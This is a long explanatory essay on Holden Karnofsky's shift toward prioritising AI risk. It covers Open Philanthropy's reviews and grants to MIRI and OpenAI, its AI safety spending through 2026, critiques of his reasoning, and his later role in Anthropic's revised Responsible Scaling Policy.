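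Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2016, but only after a long and mostly unfavorable review. This suggests that Karnofsky had not simply adopted MIRI's views, which would have made MIRI an obvious candidate for a large grant.

MIRI supplied five papers or results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. All belonged to its "Agent Foundations" programme. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or refute. Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had collaborated with MIRI, served as technical advisers, and two of them read each of the four written papers. The outside reviewers of these papers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential,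 so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safety. Karnofsky, Beckstead, Dewey and the advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy published an unusually frank account of the findings. Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was a paper on how a proof-checking system can reason about itself. One summary of the advisers' discussion compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" would produce in one to three years. The advisers also strongly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that had made the cause so urgent for Karnofsky.

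MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in advance that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Soares gave one of the papers only an 8% chance of striking outside reviewers as good on its own. If MIRI was right, bad reviews were likely whether or not the research was good, so they are weak evidence, for the same reason that experts' silence was in 2012. But a donor who accepts this argument has trouble telling good research from bad. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews except the long conversations it was already having with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers, and those didn't convince it either.

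Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It rejected a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It thought a case could be made for any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the figure it felt would best signal its attitude.

Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been writing about the value alignment problem in depth since at least 2001, when very few others were, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support. Its pessimism about standard safety methods added variety to a tiny field, and some of its staff were moving into machine learning. Open Philanthropy also felt it owed MIRI part of the money for the considerable time MIRI had put into the review. Finally, Open Philanthropy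 was unsure of its verdict, and Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

On the other hand, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Doubts about MIRI's research had replaced the 2012 complaints about lost money and missing plans.

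Open Philanthropy expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. Instead, it renewed the grant in October 2017 at $3.75 million over three years, expecting the money to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

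One enthusiast is weak evidence that MIRI's research was good on the whole, and most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. But the outside reviewers of 2016 had never seen logical induction, so the new review didn't contradict theirs. Open Philanthropy also concluded only that MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. A single well-qualified enthusiast is stronger evidence for that claim, which can be enough to justify a grant under hits-based giving.

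In February 2019 MIRI received another grant, which was increased to $2,652,500 that November. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* attributes the amount to the combined judgments of a "committee for effective altruism support". A general grant of $7,703,750 followed in 2020, bringing the total for the four general grants to about $14.6 million.

A standing committee for such grants was a large change from Karnofsky's low opinion of the community in its early days. By 2016 Open Philanthropy was already funding the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically talented students. Both had received substantial early support from MIRI, which Karnofsky had criticised in 2012 for spending its time on rationality training. The funding continued, and Berger, by then chief executive, said in an interview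 with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that "we do fund a lot of the EA infrastructure".

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, sixty times its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit lab, founded in 2015 to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. It would give $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work jointly with another board member.

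Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived early, a leading lab would have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two labs that best combined cutting-edge research, top talent and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. Karnofsky could argue for alignment research from inside such a lab and help safety work gain respect elsewhere. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away, so it preferred a position from which it could react to events over a bet on one line of research.

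On the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI, which received the grant. It also disclosed that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. According to the page, Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading labs based largely on its technical advisers' views. It also consulted other labs and safety organisations before it decided.

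Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell analyst, criticised the grant the next month in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). Some people thought the seat was cheap, because $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. Hoffman argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, the lab must be getting something else in return, namely Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He argued that future donors would see the grant and assume that people worried about AI risk approved of the lab.

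Commenters replied that OpenAI had famous founders and no obvious need for an endorsement, and that it could not yet spend money that had only been pledged. Hoffman answered that a grant large enough to matter would be worse, because it would help expand a lab that he believed was increasing the risk. This is a serious worry because the grant was large relative to OpenAI's actual spending. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so the grant's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of its costs.

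Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. The grant was also largely a way to take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, defended the grant on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without it. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier. He remembered the attitude of Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, as "we'd love to have you. no worries if not." If he is right, the grant probably did little to speed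 up AI, but his account also supports Hoffman's premise that OpenAI didn't need the money.

The benefits are harder to establish. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what difference any one board member makes. No public record shows whether the partnership led to concrete changes at OpenAI, a question Open Philanthropy set itself in 2017. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year Daniela and Dario Amodei launched a competitor, Anthropic. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days, which suggests that board seats carried less power than the grant's supporters had hoped.

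### Spending up to 2026

The most recent totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a post from late 2026.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity, counted separately | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

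The AI total for 2026 is a forecast and covers more than research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the technical safety team's grants at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. In that letter, dated March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

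The figures are also commitments, so a grant that runs for several years can count in full in the year of the decision. This may explain why they don't match the organisation's overall total. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and The Next Web reported that about half of this was for GiveWell's recommended charities. That half, plus over $1 billion for AI and $150 million for biosecurity, already exceeds $2 billion.

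Grantmaking had also become much faster. In 2016 Open Philanthropy consulted a dozen reviewers and advisers before giving MIRI $500,000. In 2026 it took 12 days from its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million for the institute he founded, which will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

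### How much was due to Karnofsky

Karnofsky had no direct part in most of this growth. He and Berger had divided the leadership, and Karnofsky described his share in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* as the causes aimed at the very long-run future. He helped run the organisation until July 2023 and left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Karnofsky explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he no longer did much grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about his role, especially since he was married to the president of a major AI company. He stayed on the board for the time being.

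Karnofsky has a much better claim to credit for the early decisions. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz had partnered with GiveWell instead of hiring their own staff at Good Ventures. Karnofsky's opinions could therefore influence how a very large fortune was spent unusually directly. Moskovitz wrote that other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned AI at all. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, listed among Karnofsky's main contributions "changing his mind" and leading the organisation to put substantially more weight on global catastrophic risks.

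Both tributes marked Karnofsky's departure, when colleagues tend to be generous. Better evidence comes from June 2014, when Karnofsky publicly rated the cause higher than Berger did. In the 2026 letter, Berger recalls that he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. If Karnofsky had shared those doubts, AI work would probably have received less money, and later.

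Other people also pushed in the same direction as Karnofsky. Beckstead and Dewey investigated the first MIRI grant, and Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had joined GiveWell as a research analyst by August 2015. The late-2026 post credits Muehlhauser and two colleagues, Claire Zabel and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, with years of prescient work. Their influence is hard to separate from Karnofsky's because he led the organisation that employed them.

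Progress in AI explains much of the recent increase. Berger writes that he began each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and it didn't. Moskovitz had also come to expect powerful AI sooner, and thought existential risks were underfunded even without giving special weight to the distant future. By 2026 Good Ventures was eager to give faster, and Coefficient Giving was preparing for a wave of new donors. Any large funder interested in AI would have felt these pressures, whoever had led it in 2015.

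Karnofsky's change of mind probably mattered most because it brought money in early, while the field was small. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was training around 100 people at a time and reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security. A funder who waited until ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have found fewer such organisations ready to expand. Coefficient Giving's claim that it "jumpstarted" the field is slightly overstated, since Musk pledged his $10 million before Open Philanthropy made its 2015 grant.

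## The post as an example of changing one's mind in public

Karnofsky explains his old view so fully that a reader could still adopt it, whereas people who announce a change of mind often make their old view sound foolish or barely describe it. In the full write-up he gives the reasons he had at the time, links to what he wrote in 2010 and 2011, and calls his old views "fairly coherent". He also quotes his note of June 2014, so his account of at least one step of the change doesn't depend on memory.

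Karnofsky admits that he was wrong about how AI researchers would receive *Superintelligence*. The admission is a little less impressive because he wrote only that he *would have* strongly predicted a bad reception, and he doesn't point to any forecast from before the book came out. But the prediction follows so directly from his 2012 argument that he is unlikely to have misremembered it.

Karnofsky also had a practical reason to publish. Open Philanthropy gives a few individuals a lot of say over its grants, and he compared it to a hedge fund or venture capital firm, where a change in the leaders' worldview can greatly affect what the firm does.

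### His conditions and what moved him

In 2012 Karnofsky said that an authorised reply from MIRI, more impressive achievements or better endorsements could change his mind. MIRI replied but did not persuade him. It became better run, but he lists that among the lesser factors in his change of mind. The closest thing to an endorsement was Russell's agreement that there is a value alignment problem, but he was not vouching for MIRI.

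Karnofsky was moved most by learning that experts were silent because they had not engaged with the topic, which removed his main reason for doubt. This was not on the list. A condition like that is hard to write down in advance, because you would have to know which of your assumptions is wrong.

The full write-up repeats his reasons from 2012 but leaves out the conditions, so readers have to make this comparison themselves. The comparison matters because one of his new rules was to care less about missing endorsements. A sceptic could say that MIRI never met Karnofsky's standard and that he lowered it. He would answer that the standard had measured the wrong thing, and he gave evidence for that. Still, he would have set a better example if he had gone through the old conditions one by one.

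### "To what extent was I mistaken?"

Karnofsky asks this question near the end of the full write-up, and he doesn't just mean "was I wrong?" By "mistaken" he means roughly that he should have changed his mind faster and easily could have, or that he held his old views for bad reasons. He gives three examples of bad reasons:

- He had motives other than finding the truth, such as stubbornness or a wish to avoid low-status people and arguments.
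- He did not understand the basic logic of the views he was rejecting.
- He committed fallacies, or held inconsistent views, and would have changed his mind almost instantly if he had noticed.

He answers that he knows of no good way to assess this, but that it doesn't feel as if he was mistaken in this sense. He had talked at length with people who held the views he rejected. They had pointed out possible fallacies, and he had considered at the time whether he had bad motives. He thinks new observations gradually changed his mind. He adds that many people had educated themselves better than he had with comparable effort, and had rationally disagreed with him.

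The evidence for him is strongest on the second test, because he opened his 2012 critique by setting out MIRI's case step by step. His only evidence about his motives is introspection, and people are bad at noticing their own wish to avoid being associated with people who would embarrass them.

He is least convincing on whether he could have moved faster. His position depended on why experts were silent, and he could have asked them. His team interviewed three computer scientists in 2014 and could have done so earlier. He did discuss AI with friends in technical fields before the 2012 critique, and they often found the idea of AI as a tool intuitive. But their reactions showed only that his counterargument sounded plausible, not whether experts held it or had thought about the question. In his defence, he was mostly doing this in his spare time while running a charity evaluator that had no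 AI programme.

Two years later he was harder on himself, at least about the effective altruism community. In an interview transcribed in EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked about his biggest mistakes of the past decade. Karnofsky said that he had been too slow to get excited about effective altruism and that "waiting was a mistake". He reasoned that if he was missing something important, the people most likely to know were those who shared his goal but saw things differently. Much of what they said sounded "loopy" to him, but he thought this was a good sign because it meant their perspective really was different. This comes close to his 2016 definition of being mistaken, though he did not say the same about AI risk.

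### How people have used the post

The post drew little attention at first. It has 19 points and no comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a review of that year's main effective altruism conference, posted the same month, has 42 comments. Open Philanthropy listed the post under "Notable Lessons" on its website.

Since then, Forum users have occasionally cited the post, mostly as history. One user cited it when someone asked for examples of causes that had gained or lost support among effective altruists. In a LessWrong thread about the 2012 critique, from around the end of 2021, a commenter vaguely recalled that Karnofsky had written something about why he changed his mind, but could not immediately find it.

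Karnofsky himself brought up the post when Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, asked whether Open Philanthropy had picked the right causes. He described a series of major changes of opinion that "all kind of coincided". These few mentions over ten years are hardly enough to call the post influential as a model for other people.

One Forum commenter complained in 2017 that the post was hard to parse, even though Karnofsky was trying to be concrete. Karnofsky replied that such posts condense views that rest on many premises, some hard to put into words, and that he wrote them to help readers find where they disagree. The post does that fairly well, but it is much less useful for checking whether he was right.

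### Ten days later

Checking soon became harder because Open Philanthropy no longer wrote in detail about every grant, as Karnofsky (2016) announced on 16 September in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*. Until then it had published in-depth write-ups of most grants, according to *Why We Don’t Write in Detail About Every Grant*. It also began to avoid the word "transparency" because the word suggested that it would explain everything.

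Karnofsky used AI as an example of how much time it takes to explain a view publicly. His two May 2016 blog posts on AI risk had taken him more than 70 hours, plus time from many other people, and still gave only a broad outline of the case. The public rarely had useful criticisms because it never saw the full case. He also worried that some people would see a funder of AI safety as alarmist and hostile to technology, and that others would see it as obsessed with technology. Open Philanthropy would rely on serious criticism from the communities that knew the most about each issue.

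This makes it awkward to hold him up as an example. GiveWell had started from the belief that donors should be able to inspect the reasoning behind a recommendation. Karnofsky now thought this standard suited GiveWell but not Open Philanthropy. He promised to keep blogging about his big changes of mind, but readers would see less of the material they needed to judge them.

It also fits how he had changed his mind, mostly in private and through friends who worked in machine learning. The public replies of 2012 had not moved him. Early in 2017 he said he was hard-pressed to think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had changed his organisation's views.

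There is a good case for the policy. Open Philanthropy still published far more than other funders. Staff also have less time to find good grants if they spend weeks on write-ups that few people can usefully criticise. By 2018 Karnofsky also regretted some of his early writing, which he thought had been careless and aimed too much at getting attention.

### Objections to his reasoning

Karnofsky writes that his three changes of view were driven partly "by each other". He trusted the effective altruism community more because it had spotted AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously because he trusted the community more. If he counted both steps in full, he could grow more and more certain of both beliefs without any new evidence. He also credited the community with a "genuine early insight", which assumes the risk is real.

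There was some double counting, but each of Karnofsky's changes of mind has support of its own. Without AI, he would still have the community's record on other causes and what he had read about the history of philanthropy and science. His main evidence about AI, the reaction of AI researchers, doesn't depend on the other two topics.

**He was surrounded by people who agreed with him.** Open Philanthropy drew staff and advisers from the network whose views it was assessing, and it also funded much of that network. Agreement from people who depended on its grants was weak evidence that those views were right. Wiblin disclosed in the 2018 interview that Good Ventures was the largest funder of his own employer, 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky knew that funding can make people less candid, and he told Wiblin the old joke that giving away a fortune makes anyone funny, since people laugh to stay on the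 donor's good side.

Open Philanthropy's best answer to the objection was to write its arguments down. Around the start of 2019, it set up a team to investigate and document the main beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially those about AI. Carlsmith, who joined the team and later led it, sums up the hypotheses about AI as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad" in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Outsiders can criticise a published report, which they can't do with a private conversation. But publishing only partly answers the objection, because the team worked for the organisation whose beliefs it was testing, and Carlsmith then moved to Anthropic.

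Open Philanthropy also limited how much money it would misspend if it was wrong. In the conversation with MacAskill, Karnofsky described splitting the money into buckets based on different assumptions, such as one for giving that places a very high value on the far future and one for giving that benefits people alive today. If the case for AI risk had turned out to be an illusion of his social circle, only part of the money would have gone to it.

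Karnofsky admits in the interview with Wiblin that the philanthropy case studies that influenced him were cherry-picked. He had started with a book that described a hundred successes in about two pages each. One was the contraceptive pill, whose researchers couldn't go ahead until Katharine McCormick wrote them a $40,000 cheque.

A book of successes can show how large a success can be, but not how often donors fail, and hits-based giving depends on both. If one grant in ten succeeds, a success has to be worth more than ten times the cost of an average grant to make up for the failures. At one in a thousand, it has to be worth more than a thousand times the cost. Karnofsky used one in ten as an illustration, but the book lacks the record of failures needed to check whether that is realistic. Open Philanthropy hired historians to check whether philanthropy deserved the credit in some of the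 more interesting cases, which guards against exaggerated successes but doesn't fill in the missing failures. The history is good evidence that a donor can do a lot of good without much feedback, but poor evidence of how often to expect it.

A critic could say that Karnofsky changed his position only when it was safe to. He first heard the arguments in 2007, but made AI a priority only after the good reception of *Superintelligence*, a friendly conference and a gift from Musk. The dates weaken this criticism a little, because he was already leaning towards the cause in June 2014, before he had seen how people received the book. He was also trying to find out what experts thought, so their reaction gave him evidence as well as making the change safer.

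He recognized that he could still have waited too long. In 2015 he worried that whatever had convinced him had also convinced other funders, so that the cause was "no longer promising just as I saw the case for it". He looked into it and decided that there was still plenty to do, but a donor who waits for an idea to become respectable will sometimes find little left to do.

Somebody at MIRI might object that Karnofsky still deferred too much to mainstream researchers. By 2015 he had concluded that no field had the relevant expertise, yet he still cared a lot about what machine learning researchers thought of Bostrom's book, and he asked computer science professors to review MIRI's papers.

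This objection confuses how likely a catastrophe was with whether the arguments were technically sound. Machine learning researchers hadn't studied the likelihood, so they couldn't tell Karnofsky what it was, but they could tell him whether the arguments contained a technical blunder, just as professors can judge whether a proof is original. His mistake in 2012, which he later tried to stop making, was to treat the researchers' lack of interest as a judgment about the risk.

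### His judgments in 2026

Karnofsky's 2016 view that experts had neglected AI risk, not refuted it, has held up well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, now warn publicly about the risk, although Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, disagrees. If there had been a decisive counterargument in 2012, somebody would probably have produced it by now. Karnofsky's claim that no field had the relevant expertise was true when he made it but is now out of date, partly because Open Philanthropy paid to build one.

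Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years runs until 2036. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but it already does a good deal of skilled programming and research, and 10% now looks cautious. No single outcome can prove such an estimate right or wrong, but his decision to start preparing early because of it looks better than it did in 2016.

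Karnofsky had come to suspect that agents might be easier to build than tools, because of reinforcement learning. But the first widely used language models learned mainly by predicting text, and they did little besides answer questions. About eleven years after the 2012 critique, one Forum commenter judged that both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another replied that developers were still heading towards agents by default, and promised to admit having been very wrong if, in five more years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people.

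It took less time than that. Current systems often work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. So Karnofsky was right in 2016 to stop relying on tools, though not quite for the reason he gave. Tools were feasible, and developers built them, but then turned them into agents because agents are more useful, and nothing in his 2012 argument countered that.

### Later changes of mind, and his job at Anthropic

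Karnofsky kept revising his views. In 2018 he told MacAskill that he had grown more excited about work on the long-term future, because humanity might be living through its most important century. In 2022 he warned effective altruists about the dangers of trying to maximise the good.

His most contested reversal concerns Anthropic, where he now works. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president, so he has a family interest in the company and presumably a financial one. Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks from AI (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0, which came out on 24 February 2026.

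On the same day, Karnofsky published his own view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes two arguments for the change. The first is that the overall risk depends on every leading developer, so if Anthropic slows down alone, less responsible companies may take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because doing so would trigger very burdensome safeguards or even a pause.

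The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He reported that Karnofsky considers making specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals, and noted that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accused Karnofsky of treating competitive pressure as a fact of nature when governments could change it.

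In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person told Karnofsky that other employees had presented the old policy as an explicit commitment, but that his own remarks had been consistent over time. Another commenter disagreed, citing Karnofsky's report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. An if-then commitment is a promise to adopt particular safeguards if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. Karnofsky had argued for such promises, so dropping them is a real change of position, though learning from two years of practice is a respectable reason for it. It is also the kind of reason he would have liked in 2007, when he trusted trial and adjustment over advance plans.

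The two reversals differ in who benefits. In 2016 Karnofsky argued for spending a donor's money on a problem he had once dismissed, whereas in 2026 he argued for loosening the rules on his own employer. His 2026 arguments may be just as good, but readers have more reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on his word. The current version of those rules, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, provides for published risk reports and outside reviews of them.
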